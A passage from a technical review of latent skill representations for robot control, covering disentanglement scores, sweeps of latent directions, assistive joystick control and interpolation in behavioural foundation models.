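Each trained policy ran for 100,000 steps with a new random skill drawn every 50 steps, giving 2,000 draws. The DCI factors were the state factors, divided into discrete ranges. The baseline was a multi-channel DIAYN with the same latent components but a reward only for identifying the latent as a whole. The table gives averages over three training runs.

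| Environment | Method | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner: an agent moves, collects ammunition and shoots | DUSDi | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
| | Multi-channel DIAYN | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle: ten agents, each with its own station | DUSDi | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.849 |
| | Multi-channel DIAYN | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.791 |
| iGibson: a simulated household robot | DUSDi | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
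| | Multi-channel DIAYN | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.752 |

The two methods have fairly similar informativeness but different disentanglement. In 2D Gunner, which has three factors, a component scores 0.864 if about 97% of its importance is for one factor. A score of 0.016 corresponds to a nearly even split, such as 41%, 33% and 26%. The multi-channel DIAYN latent as a whole predicts a lot about what the agent will do, but its individual components have almost no separate meaning.

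DUSDi's high scores are partly circular too, because DCI used the same factors as the reward. The near-zero scores for multi-channel DIAYN are more informative, because they show that rewarding distinguishable behaviour did not by itself separate the components.

The random draws also make these scores stronger evidence than DCI scores on ordinary data. Because the experimenters drew each component independently of the others and of the state, an association between a component and a factor reflects an effect of that component, at least on average. However, the five values are unordered labels, so a component can be disentangled without offering graded control. An operator may know that a component controls ammunition, but the method does not place value 3 between values 2 and 4.

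Separate components should also be easier to learn to use. Three components with five values each have 125 combinations, but if each component affects only its own factor, a learner can see the effect of each value in five trials by changing all three at once. DUSDi did much better than earlier methods on later tasks that required controlling several things together. On a simulated two-legged walker, it did about as well as those methods. Hu and colleagues had expected this, because the walker's tasks mostly involve moving its centre of mass. They did not report DCI scores for the walker, which is the environment most like the Ant.

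### Why distinguishable behaviour is not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that helps explain the near-zero scores. If a latent has two or more independent coefficients, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve its distribution exactly while making every new coefficient depend on every old one. For example, a 45° rotation does this to two independent normal coefficients of equal variance. The original and transformed latents can generate identical data, so no method can tell them apart from the data alone. Choosing between them requires an assumption about the model or the data.

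The same argument applies to skills. If we replace a policy π(a | s, z) with π(a | s, f(z)), where f is such a transformation, the agent performs the same behaviours as often as before, and the mutual information between skill and state is unchanged.

Suppose a 2D Gunner policy has learned 125 behaviours that form a perfect 5 × 5 × 5 grid. The 125 combinations of component values can be assigned to these behaviours in 125!, or about 10²⁰⁹, ways. Only (5!)³ × 3!, or about 10⁷, of these assignments keep one component for each factor. An ideal version of DIAYN's reward is the same for all 125! assignments. Neural networks may learn some assignments more easily than others, but the score of 0.016 suggests that this did little to separate the components.

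Hu and colleagues use the theorem to criticise an earlier skill-discovery method that relied on a statistical penalty on the latent. In DUSDi, a person supplies the missing assumption by dividing the state into factors and assigning a component to each.

### Latents that represent directions

LSD, the method that Park, Choi and colleagues proposed in 2022, does not need a list of factors. It treats the latent as a direction of travel and maximises the average of

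(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀ z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Here s_0 and s_T are the first and last states of an episode, and φ is a network that maps a state to a vector the size of z. The product is large when the agent's displacement, as φ measures it, is long and points along z. The constraint stops φ from exaggerating small movements, so the agent must change its state substantially. With a two-dimensional latent, the Ant learned to walk far in almost every direction.

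To see what the latent represented, the researchers computed correlations between state variables and latent dimensions. The latent correlated mainly with the Ant's x and y position, while the output of φ had almost no correlation with the eight leg-joint angles. A correlation matrix resembles a DCI importance matrix, but it misses nonlinear relationships. It also doesn't show that the latent has no effect on the legs, because the legs swing back and forth whichever way the robot walks, so their angles indicate little about its heading.

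With three, four or five latent dimensions, the Ant still learned mostly to walk, and some skills moved it in the same direction as others. It could move across the floor in only two dimensions, and the other parts of its state had less room for large changes. The extra coefficients gave an operator more numbers to set but did not add as many new behaviours.

In a separate version with 16 discrete skills, the Ant learned five ways of moving about, six rotations, three poses and two flips. Some of these skills correlated strongly with the robot's orientation.

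LSD's distance compares state variables directly, which makes little sense for camera images. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced it with the smallest number of steps from one state to another. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a linear version with a squared objective is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In METRA's case, these are the directions in which states are the most steps apart. With two latent dimensions, φ learned x–y position both for the Ant and for a humanoid that received only camera images. The humanoid walked on a floor with a colour gradient, so the images showed where it was.

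Neither objective links a coefficient to a particular axis. Rotating φ and z together changes no inner products or distances, and if the method draws z equally from all directions, the distribution of skills also stays the same. This applies to METRA's principal components too, because any rotation of them within the space they span satisfies the objective equally well. Disentanglement scores could therefore vary anywhere from 0 to 1 between training runs, even if the whole vector gave an operator equally good control in every run.

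An operator can use the vector z without interpreting its coefficients. To reach a goal g from state s, LSD and METRA both set z to the direction of φ(g) − φ(s). In a toy environment where the state was only a position, LSD trained from starting points within 10 units of the origin along each axis. With this formula, it reached 92% of goals drawn from up to 80 units away, while DIAYN reached 5%. But neither LSD nor METRA uses the length of z, so the operator can't use it to control speed.

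A later proof makes the same limit explicit. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Contrastive Successor Features, a method whose reward is also an inner product between z and a change in learned features. They showed that the learned features φ recover changes in the true state up to a linear transformation:

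φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s),

where o and o′ are successive observations, s and s′ are the true states behind them, and A is an unknown matrix. The proof assumes that

- the policy is already diverse enough for each change of state to identify one skill;
- training reaches the best possible solution;
- changes of state all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions;
- for any one skill, the changes cluster around that skill's direction in a specific way.

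Reizinger and colleagues cite measurements of learned features to support the last two assumptions, but those assumptions concern the true states. If all the conditions hold, the theorem implies that a linear probe can recover the changes in state. It implies nothing about single coefficients, because A can mix them all.

The distance between states can also be measured by how much their descriptions differ. In *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe each state. A user's prompt specified what to describe, such as how far a robot arm was from an object, so changes that left the description the same did not add to the distance.

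| Method | Built-in assumption | What it leaves arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | States should reveal which skill is running | Which behaviour each skill number selects |
| DUSDi | A person's division of the state, with one component per factor | What each value of a component does |
| LSD | The most important differences are large changes in the state variables | Rotations of the latent |
| METRA | The most important differences take many steps to cross | Rotations of the latent |
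| Language Guided Skill Discovery | The most important differences change a language model's description | Rotations of the latent |

### Factorised skills on a real robot

Until recently, almost all of this work was done in simulation. Cathomen and colleagues applied factorised skills to ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. They divided its state into position, velocity, turning rate, height and tilt, and chose a training method to suit each factor. They chose METRA for position, which is unbounded, and DIAYN with DUSDi's penalty for bounded quantities such as turning rate. They also changed METRA's reward during training so that the length of z affected speed.

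After training in simulation, Cathomen and colleagues set the components by hand on the real robot. Without further training, it walked while pitching its body and crouched while turning. These demonstrations are closer to what an operator needs than a DCI score is, because someone used the components as controls. But they included no measurements of how much each component disturbed the others. Cathomen and colleagues did not report DCI. In simulation, they scored the skill factors with the same discriminators and encoders that had supplied the training rewards, so those scores are also circular.

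They also found that a latent can become easier to interpret without its disentanglement score improving. They added mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data, for example by swapping left and right. This often lowered the scores of factors trained with METRA and made little difference to those trained with DIAYN, but it made the skills easier to understand. The robot learned to turn evenly in both directions, whereas without mirroring its turns often favoured one side.

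They also found that when a METRA factor had more than three latent dimensions, the policy consistently learned to ignore the extra ones. LSD had shown a similar limit on the Ant.

Dividing the state was not enough to make the skills useful. The researchers trained a second policy to choose skills to take the robot to random points on rough ground. With METRA for position and DIAYN for turning, it reached 80% of the goals, against 87% for a similar system built on a hand-designed velocity controller. With DIAYN for both factors, it reached only 4%, although its latent also had a separate component for each. The 80% figure varied widely between runs, but the gap between the two versions is large. The robot covered much less ground with DIAYN alone, so the separate position component helped little.

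The designer's choices also limited what the robot could learn. When Cathomen and colleagues added a factor for each foot, mirroring suppressed foot-lifting altogether, and without mirroring the robot learned to lift only one of its four feet.

Capone and colleagues described the gating vector as axis-aligned, but they did not use such a list of factors for it. If Locatello and colleagues' argument is right, any alignment would have to come from some other feature of the network or its training, and Capone and colleagues have not identified one.

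## Manipulation tests that change one coefficient or direction

Researchers usually compute disentanglement scores from recorded associations between a latent and behaviour. Those scores can suggest what a coefficient does, but to learn what happens when an operator increases it, researchers have to increase it and watch the robot. Capone and colleagues rotated and scaled their whole gating vector, whereas the tests below change only one coefficient or one direction in latent space.

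### How to run a sweep

A sweep replaces the latent z with

z′ = z + a·v,

where v is a direction of length 1 and a is the amplitude. To test a single coefficient, the researcher points v along that coefficient's axis. The procedure is the same for any direction:

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that the policy cannot adapt to the change.
2. Choose several starting states and run the policy from each with a = 0, as a baseline.
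3. Run it again from the same states at several positive and negative values of a.
4. Measure the intended effect, such as a change of heading, and everything that should stay the same, such as speed, posture and the number of falls.
5. Repeat from other states and during other behaviours.
6. Repeat with random directions of the same length.

Testing both positive and negative values of a helps to distinguish controlling a behavior from disrupting it. If the Ant slows down at both a = 2 and a = −2, the change along v is probably disturbing its gait rather than controlling its speed.

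Changing the latent by the same amount in random directions tests how much the robot reacts to any change of that size. In a latent with d coefficients, a random direction typically has an overlap of 1/√d with v. If behaviour responded only to v, and in proportion, random directions in a latent of 64 numbers would have about an eighth of v's effect. If a random direction turned the robot nearly as far as v, that would suggest that v is not a special control for heading. With only two coefficients, the typical overlap is 0.71, so this comparison is not very informative.

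### Sweeping the goals of a robot arm

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) reports an early sweep of single coefficients, in which each latent dimension moved an object along its own axis. The researchers correlated each coefficient with the object's final position across a grid of latent goals. They did the same for SkewFit, which learns its latent from images without labels. Because SkewFit has no designated X or Y coefficient, they used the ones that correlated best with the object's true position.

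| Objects on the table | Axis | SkewFit | Weakly supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| 1 | Y | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| 2 | X | 0.59 ± 0.50 | 0.69 ± 0.37 |
| 2 | Y | 0.44 ± 0.68 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | X | 0.44 ± 1.05 | 0.78 ± 0.11 |
| 3 | Y | 0.38 ± 1.44 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs. With three objects, SkewFit's intervals are wider than the full range of a correlation (−1 to 1), so its results differed greatly from run to run.

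The researchers also measured how well the latents encoded an object's position before any policy used them. With three objects, the weakly supervised encoder's correlations were 0.96 for X and 0.92 for Y, compared with 0.12 and 0.15 for SkewFit's encoder. SkewFit's problem therefore seems to come mostly from its encoder. The weakly supervised method's X correlation fell from 0.96 in the encoder to 0.78 in the sweep, so the coefficient was better for reading the object's position than for controlling it.

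Low correlations for single coefficients do not show that SkewFit's latent is useless as a control. Position might depend on a combination of several coefficients, which a regression on all of them would have tested. The table also does not report how far the X coefficient moved the object along Y or whether it disturbed the other objects, so it cannot be used to judge selectivity.

### Finding directions without labels

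A direction can have a clear effect even if no single coefficient does. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Expressive and Compositional Motion Representation via Spectral Skills*, look for such directions in a latent that controls a humanoid robot. An encoder compresses a fifth of a second of recorded human movement into 64 numbers, called a spectral skill. A second network predicts the movement that follows, and the skill z enters this predictor only through an affine expression, Az + b. For fixed values of its other inputs, including the recent movement, changing z by δ changes one step of the prediction by exactly

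J·δ,

where the matrix J does not depend on z.

To find directions with large effects, Wu and colleagues averaged JᵀJ over many recorded situations and took the eigenvectors of the result. A unit change along the top eigenvector alters the predicted movement more, on average, than a unit change in any other direction. Each later eigenvector has the largest average effect of any direction at right angles to the earlier ones. These directions rotate with the latent space, so they do not depend on the choice of axes, but stretching the space would change them.

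The formula applies to the predictor, not the robot. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, makes a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints follow the recorded movements. Its input is the 64 numbers concatenated with readings from the robot's body. This design does not guarantee that the robot's response will be graded or additive, so a sweep could have failed.

Wu and colleagues froze the controller, played back the skills of a recorded walk, and added one direction, multiplied by an amplitude, to every skill. One unit of amplitude is about 1.25 standard deviations of the skills in the training data. The top half of the table below shows a sweep along a direction that raises the right arm. A more negative shoulder angle means a higher arm.

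| Change to the walking skill | Right shoulder (rad) | Left shoulder (rad) | Heading (°) | Speed (m/s) | Left foot height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | −0.04 | −2 | 0.71 | 15.6 |
| Right-arm direction, amplitude 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 | +4 | 0.74 | 14.8 |
| Right-arm direction, amplitude 2 | −0.97 | −0.12 | +6 | 0.75 | 14.6 |
| Right-arm direction, amplitude 3 | −1.51 | −0.15 | +20 | 0.73 | 14.0 |
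| Right-arm direction, amplitude 4 | −2.01 | −0.18 | +41 | 0.64 | 12.7 |
| Arm-raising clip minus standing clip, × 0.75 | −1.64 | +0.33 | −55 | 0.66 | 23.7 |
| Average standing skill with arm raised minus without, × 1 | −1.70 | −0.68 | +10 | 0.90 | 22.9 |
| Average walking skill with arm raised minus without, × 1 | −1.56 | −0.91 | +77 | 0.44 | 22.4 |

The right arm rises by roughly half a radian per unit, which is close to a graded control. The heading barely changes up to amplitude 2 but is off by 43° at amplitude 4. Testing only at a small amplitude would have made the direction look more selective than it is.

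In the bottom three rows, the researchers raised the arm by adding the difference between two recorded skills or two averages. The arm rises about as far as at amplitude 3, but the left arm and left foot move much more. These differences are a more demanding comparison than random directions because they also raise the arm. All figures in this table come from one seed.

Wu and colleagues write that each spectral direction changes "one and only one aspect of the motion". That claim is too strong for the right-arm direction, although this direction mainly affects one arm.

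The researchers tested all 64 eigenvectors on the walk, in both signs, instead of random directions. Thirty worked in both signs and 26 in one, while the other eight either made the robot fall in both signs or had weak effects. The strongest directions each moved a single arm. The eigenvectors from the eleventh onwards have nearly equal predicted strengths, so individually they are almost as arbitrary as the axes of a rotated latent. Thirty-six of these 54 directions mainly turned the robot once amplified. Many different changes to a walking skill evidently make this robot turn, so a direction that turns it is weaker evidence of a dedicated control than one that lifts a single arm.

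### Why one action and a whole rollout can disagree

A researcher can measure a change's effect on the next action or on several seconds of behaviour, and the results may differ because small changes accumulate. At amplitude 2, the turn direction rotated the walking humanoid by about 130° in four seconds. The controller acts 50 times a second, so the rotation averaged only about 0.65° per action, which a test of single actions could easily miss.

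Feedback can also partly cancel a change. Wu and colleagues measured the average joint shift in each steered run, then added the same shift to the joint targets without changing the skill. The controller partly corrected for it, so the robot reached only 76% of the steered pose. Copying a turn this way rotated the robot by a median of 68°, compared with 279° under steering. When they added the shift to the controller's action instead, the robot overshot the pose by 30%, because the controller receives its previous action as an input. An altered action therefore does not determine how the robot's posture will change over the next few seconds.

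The component that supplies the base latent can also undo the manipulation. The encoder can represent a planned movement relative to the robot's current heading, so if it recomputed the skill after every turn, the new skill might steer the robot back. Wu and colleagues avoided this by replaying a fixed sequence of skills. This tests the controller without this interference, but the same setting might turn the robot less when a planner keeps updating the skill.

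Tests of single actions are still useful for checking a mathematical property, such as whether the effects of two changes to a bilinear policy are additive, but claims about steering a robot need to be tested on whole rollouts.

### The same direction during other behaviours

Wu and colleagues tested 19 of the directions during five base skills: a walk, a jog, a squat, a backward walk, and carrying something with both hands. They counted a direction as working if its positive and negative signs had clear, opposite effects and the robot stayed up. Fourteen directions worked during the carry, 13 during the walk and only 7 during the squat. Five arm directions worked with all five skills. One direction raises the feet during a walk, but at amplitude 2 it made the robot fall during three of the five skills.

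A name such as "high steps" therefore describes what a direction does during a particular behaviour. This is consistent with the mathematics, since J depends on the recent movement, though not on z. Arm directions may transfer better because the arms do not carry the robot's weight.

The off-target effects can change even when the intended effects persist. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues added the right-arm, turn and high-steps directions one after another, at amplitudes of 2, 1.2 and 1.2. The table shows averages over three seeds with random variation in friction, body mass and starting pose. Each of the middle three columns compares the robot before and after adding one direction, and the last compares the unsteered robot with one steered along all three.

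| Base skill | Right shoulder (rad) | Turning rate (°/s) | Left foot height (cm) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward walk | 0.05 → −0.76 | 3 → 35 | 14 → 19 | 0.98 → 1.11 |
| Jog | −0.10 → −1.10 | 3 → 42 | 16 → 27 | 1.21 → 1.49 |
| Backward walk | −0.15 → −1.38 | 6 → 45 | 11 → 19 | 0.84 → 0.38 |

All three directions do what their names suggest with each base skill. However, the combination speeds up the forward walk and the jog while more than halving the speed of the backward walk. An operator who had learned the controls on the forward walk would not expect the slowdown.

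With the right arm raised at amplitude 1.8, the walking robot stayed up after a push in all five seeds.

Results were less favourable under a stricter test, in which a run passed only if the robot stayed up and the attribute changed by at least half of a set goal, such as a 90° turn. Speed also had to stay within 30% of the base skill's and heading within 27°, unless they were the target. Directions chosen on the walk passed in 6 of 20 combinations of attribute and base skill. They passed with three of the five base skills for raising the right arm, two for turning, one for speed and none for spreading both arms. Principal components of the command codes in SONIC, another humanoid controller, also passed in 6 of 20. The two controllers ran in different simulators, which limits the comparison, but the equal scores give no evidence that the affine predictor made ready-made directions more useful.

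The predictor helped more when the researchers used J to calculate a direction for a chosen target. Those directions passed in 28 of 45 runs. The researchers also used J to place the standing robot's hand at requested points. The median error was 10.1 cm, which fell to 4.6 cm after they corrected for errors measured in a first attempt. The useful interface here is the calculation that turns a request into a latent, much as it is with the prompts for Li and colleagues' humanoid.

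### Combined changes and the edge of the training range

In one simulated test, the effects of two directions added almost exactly. When Wu and colleagues made a walking robot raise its right arm and turn left, it turned by 144°, compared with 143° for the sum of the separate runs. When they also lowered its stance, it turned by 152° instead of the expected 141°. But when they scheduled four directions that partly overlapped in time, the robot turned by 15° instead of the expected 85°. That was a single run, and it suggests that effects that add for two controls may not add for larger combinations.

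One way a sweep can leave the training range is by producing a latent unlike any the controller received in training. In the runs with one direction, the steered skills were typically 3.42 units from the nearest training skill. Training skills are typically 2.79 units from their nearest neighbour in another clip, and 99% are within 4.90. Most of these settings were therefore a little unusual but not extreme.

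The requested behaviour can also be new. Wu and colleagues searched about 1.7 million one-second stretches of training movement for ones that resembled the base skill and showed at least 80% of each steered change. They found none for the backward walk with a raised arm and a turn, yet the robot performed this combination in every seed without falling. This is good evidence that the controller can combine familiar changes in an unfamiliar way. It doesn't show that a much larger amplitude would work, since the network was never trained on one. In a ReLU network with a concatenated latent, the effect may level off, as in the limiter example, or reverse.

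### Scores for selective interventions

A score can make the many measurements from a sweep easier to compare. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses two such scores for SAIL, a model of human skill that is not a reinforcement-learning policy. SAIL gives each racing driver or baseball player a latent, divided into slices for subskills such as vehicle handling and gaze control, and predicts how that person will move.

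The targeted change index asks whether replacing one slice mainly changes the features that belong to it. The relative influence ratio asks whether a feature responds more to its own slice than to the others. Schrum and colleagues define both in words. If E_kj is the size of the change in feature j after a change to slice k, and each slice has one target feature, they could be written roughly as

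- targeted change index for slice k = E_kk / Σ_j E_kj;
- relative influence ratio for slice k = E_kk / average of E_lk over the other slices l.

Suppose changing the handling slice moves a handling feature by 8 and a gaze feature by 2, while changing the gaze slice moves the handling feature by 4 and the gaze feature by 6. Handling then has an index of 0.8 and a ratio of 2, and gaze has an index of 0.6 and a ratio of 3. The handling slice is more selective, but the gaze feature is less affected by the other slice. This distinction is similar to the one between disentanglement and completeness, but it uses measured effects instead of a probe's weights.

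Schrum and colleagues trained for selectivity by replacing the slice of one person's latent for a given subskill with another person's slice. They penalised the model unless its predicted movement matched the second person's measurement for that subskill. They then trained a version without the swaps. The table gives means and standard errors, including for the alignment ratio, which measures how much better each slice predicts measurements of its own subskill than measurements of other subskills.

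| Score | Racing, with swaps | Racing, without | Baseball, with swaps | Baseball, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment ratio | 3.25 ± 0.79 | 1.24 ± 0.08 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.02 |
| Targeted change index | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.89 ± 0.10 | 0.146 ± 0.019 | 0.139 ± 0.013 |
| Relative influence ratio | 2.11 ± 0.46 | 1.76 ± 0.19 | 1.24 ± 0.05 | 1.13 ± 0.18 |

Schrum and colleagues conclude that removing the swaps substantially reduced all three scores. The table supports this for the alignment ratio, which is a decoding score, but the drops in the two intervention scores are small compared with their standard errors. In baseball, the targeted change index ranged only from 0.128 to 0.146 across all seven methods, so it hardly distinguished between them.

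The model's error in predicting racing behaviour was 2.75 with or without the swaps. The intervention scores are partly circular, because training used the same kind of swap as the targeted change index. The researchers changed only the model, so the scores describe its predictions and not what would happen if a driver's gaze control improved.

### Whether a person can use the control

A direction can do well in a sweep and still be awkward to use. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, had people control a robot through learned latents. They wanted to let someone with a physical disability move a seven-joint robot arm with a two-axis joystick. An autoencoder learned a two-number latent from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, and the joystick set the two numbers directly.

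They proposed three criteria for a usable latent:

- **Controllability:** for any two states in the demonstrations, some sequence of latent actions takes the robot from one to the other.
- **Consistency:** the same latent action has a similar effect in nearby states.
- **Scaling:** larger latent actions cause larger movements.

Formally, scaling requires the movement to grow without limit as the latent grows. No real arm can do this, so scaling can hold only over a limited range.

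In simulation, Losey and colleagues tested consistency and scaling together. They applied a grid of latent values from −1 to 1 in each of 25 states and fitted a straight line relating the latent to the distance and direction the hand moved. On a task that followed a wavy path, principal component analysis, a linear method, had the best fit, with an R² of 0.99. Autoencoders whose decoder also received the robot's state scored 0.94 and 0.95. But a smooth, graded control can still fail to take the robot where the user wants to go. When the researchers searched for latent actions to reach chosen points, the autoencoders ended up only 6% and 11% as far from the target as the linear method.

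On another task, the researchers measured the angle between the directions in which the two coefficients moved the hand, ideally 90°. The average angle was 72° and 74° with state-aware decoders and 27° and 34° with ordinary ones. Even directions at right angles could be hard to interpret, because both could be diagonal to any movement the user cares about. The researchers therefore manually rotated the latent so that, for example, moving the joystick up and down tilted a glass.

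Ten people then used the joystick to position a fork above a chosen piece of food, and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. They were faster and used the joystick less than people in an existing dataset who had the robot's help in guiding the arm. That comparison is weaker than a randomised one, since different people took part. In a cooking study, 11 people tried both the latent control and a standard method that switches between moving and rotating the robot's hand. They finished faster with the latent control, and rated it easier and more natural. They could look at a sheet that explained the joystick directions, so they did not have to work out what each coefficient meant.

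Even so, the participants had no clear preference. They said they enjoyed the greater freedom of the standard method. The latent also became erratic in positions the demonstrations had not covered. One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down while pouring flour and couldn't get it back. The standard method's controls have the same meaning everywhere, which may be worth some loss of speed.

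*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth criterion, conditioning, under which the same latent action should have different effects in different contexts. Pushing the joystick right might move the arm towards a piece of tofu and, once the arm is there, tilt the fork. By this criterion, a direction that behaves differently during a walk and a squat is not necessarily defective. Some change of meaning is unavoidable when two joystick axes control seven joints. It becomes a problem when the user cannot predict it, so the paper combines conditioning with consistency between nearby states.

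The 2021 paper also notes that latent actions do not always have a nameable meaning, such as "stabbing" or "cutting". Because people disagree about which way the joystick should go, the robot learns a separate mapping from joystick to latent for each user. Two disabled adults who regularly use assistive devices to eat tried the system and completed eating tasks faster and more accurately than with a standard mapping. Like the 2019 studies, this is evidence that people can use a learned latent whose raw coefficients are not readable, provided that something translates their intentions.

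### A language model that sets the latent

In *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), a language model does the translating. A user asks a robot arm to wipe a table "a bit more firmly", and the language model picks a value for a single number z that sets the style of the movement. An encoder learns z from demonstrations, again without reinforcement learning. One term in its training loss is the average of

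(|z_i − z_j| − β·d_ij)²,

where d_ij is the distance between two demonstrated movements and β is a learned constant. The penalty favours a latent in which equal steps produce equal changes in movement, so it trains directly for graded control.

A single coefficient has no axes to rotate, but reversing the sign of z or adding a constant to it still leaves the penalty unchanged. Robledo and colleagues remove this ambiguity by labelling only the two ends of the range, for example as the gentlest and firmest wipes.

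The TacStyle experiments used a simulated wiping task, with 30 demonstrations at five heights, and a real robot that folds a T-shirt with a person, with 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. The comparison policies took language descriptions as inputs. They missed the requested style by much more than TacStyle did when only the two extremes were labeled, but their error was close to TacStyle's when every demonstrated style was labeled. Removing the proportionality penalty made little difference to wiping but clearly increased the error in folding, so the penalty seems to matter more in the harder task.

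The difference was also clear for relative requests. Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers asked five times for a slightly looser one. TacStyle loosened the fold step by step, while the language-conditioned policies soon settled on one tightness, even when the request included a description of the previous fold.

Robledo and colleagues say the structured latent lets a language model interpolate between styles without additional explanations. However, in the prompt they tell the model that styles vary linearly across the range, and that it should move by 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more". The model therefore mostly has to classify the request and do some arithmetic, and a person with a labelled slider could probably use the same control.

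Another language model wrote the requests, so it is unclear how well the system handles the vaguer requests of real users. The error measure compares the position of the robot's hand with the requested position and does not separately measure side effects, such as changes in speed. The experiments use only one style dimension, so they also leave out requests such as "firmly but slowly", which need two controls that do not interfere with each other.

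## Interpolating and replacing latents in pretrained robot policies

The sweeps above added single directions to a base skill. Someone using a large pretrained controller may have two complete latents, such as one for running and one for raising the left hand, and want to blend them or switch between them. Interpolation runs the frozen policy at points on a path from one latent to the other. Substitution replaces one latent with another and keeps everything else the same. Most of the published evidence for interpolation is videos and pictures, but a 2026 test of substitution provides counts.

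### How a prompt becomes a latent

A behavioural foundation model is a single policy, pretrained on many kinds of movement, that an operator can direct to new tasks without retraining. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* introduced the FB-CPR method in April 2025 and used it to train a simulated human figure on 29 hours of recorded movement. In November 2025, Li and colleagues' BFM-Zero adapted FB-CPR for a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

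Both methods calculate the latent from a forecast of the states the robot will visit. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the policy with latent z. Training produces two networks, F and B, whose product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) estimates how often the robot will visit a state s′, relative to how common s′ is in the stored data. Later visits count for less. Multiplying the visits by their rewards and adding them up gives the expected future reward:

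Q_r(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over stored states.

The policy learns to choose actions that make F(s, a, z)ᵀz large. Setting z to z_r therefore makes it pursue the reward r, even if training never used r. The same logic explains BFM-Zero's other prompt formulas and FB-CPR's version for motions.

| Prompt | Latent | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function r | Average of r(s)B(s) over stored states | r itself |
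| Target pose s_g | B(s_g) | A reward given only at s_g |
| Motion, in FB-CPR | Average of B over the frames of the clip | A reward for visiting the clip's states |
| Motion, in BFM-Zero | Sum of B over the next few frames, recomputed at each step | A reward for visiting the states that come next |

Doubling a reward does not change which behaviour is best, so the latent's length carries no information, and training uses latents of one fixed length. An operator therefore can't make the robot walk faster by lengthening z, as one might with the Ant's gating vector, and has to write a reward for a higher speed instead. Both methods also push the policy towards recorded human movement, so the robot does not optimise for the prompt alone.

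Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, used an autoencoder instead. The operator sets targets for some parts of the body, such as the pelvis or the hands, and a mask hides the rest. An encoder μ turns the visible targets g and the robot's recent state s into a latent, μ(s, g). A decoder computes the action from the latent and the state, without receiving the targets. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, built a larger successor using about 570 hours of recorded movement. It also encodes target poses, but gives each encoded target a fixed length.

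These prompts work fairly well. FB-CPR earned 61% as much reward, on average, as controllers trained separately for each of 45 reward functions. It reached target poses in 48% of attempts and tracked 83% of unfamiliar motions. On the real G1, BFM-Zero's combined error across 29 joints averaged 1.14 radians over six motions, compared with 0.80 in simulation. The root-mean-square error per joint was therefore roughly 12° on the robot and 9° in simulation. Li and colleagues report a gap between the two of only 0.0117 radians per joint, apparently because they divided the combined error by 29 instead of √29.

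However, the same reward prompt can give different results each time it is used. BFM-Zero computes the latent by averaging over a random sample of stored states, so repeating the calculation gives a different latent. The latents from one arm-raising reward produced visibly different behaviours, and a few of those from a reward for standing still performed very poorly.

### Two ways to interpolate

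Linear interpolation mixes two latents in proportion:

z_t = (1 − t)z₁ + t·z₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

Spherical interpolation keeps the length constant and rotates the first latent towards the second. If the angle between them is Ω, then

z_t = [sin((1 − t)Ω)·z₁ + sin(tΩ)·z₂] / sin Ω.

Linear interpolation between latents of equal length produces shorter ones, and a policy trained on latents of one length may respond unpredictably to them. When two latents are at right angles, as random pairs of long vectors nearly are, their linear midpoint has 71% of the original length. Rescaling it to that length gives the spherical midpoint. The two methods pass through the same directions but at different rates, so a quarter of the way along, the linear version has turned by 18.4° and the spherical one by 22.5°. If the latents are exact opposites, neither method gives a usable midpoint, because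 the linear midpoint is zero and the spherical formula divides by zero.

For reward prompts, linear interpolation has an exact meaning. Since z_r is an average of r(s)B(s), blending two rewards blends their latents in the same proportions:

the latent for (1 − t)r₁ + t·r₂ is (1 − t)z₁ + t·z₂.

This holds for a plain average over one fixed set of states. The FB-CPR researchers computed some reward latents with a weighted average, for which it may hold only approximately.

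The best behaviour for a blend of two rewards need not lie between the best behaviours for each. Suppose one reward gives 1 per step for running at 4 m/s and the other gives 1 per step for standing still. At t = 0.5, running and standing each get 0.5 per step, but jogging at 2 m/s gets nothing. An ideal policy would switch from running to standing at the midpoint without jogging, though a trained network might make the change gradual. Rewards for speed and for hand height don't conflict in this way, because the robot can satisfy both at once. Smooth interpolation therefore depends on which behaviours the operator combines, as well as on the latent space.

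### What the interpolation experiments measured

| Model | Change to the latent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FB-CPR | Linear path between two reward latents | Videos of a few pairs |
| BFM-Zero | Spherical midpoint of two latents | Pictures, in simulation and on the real robot |
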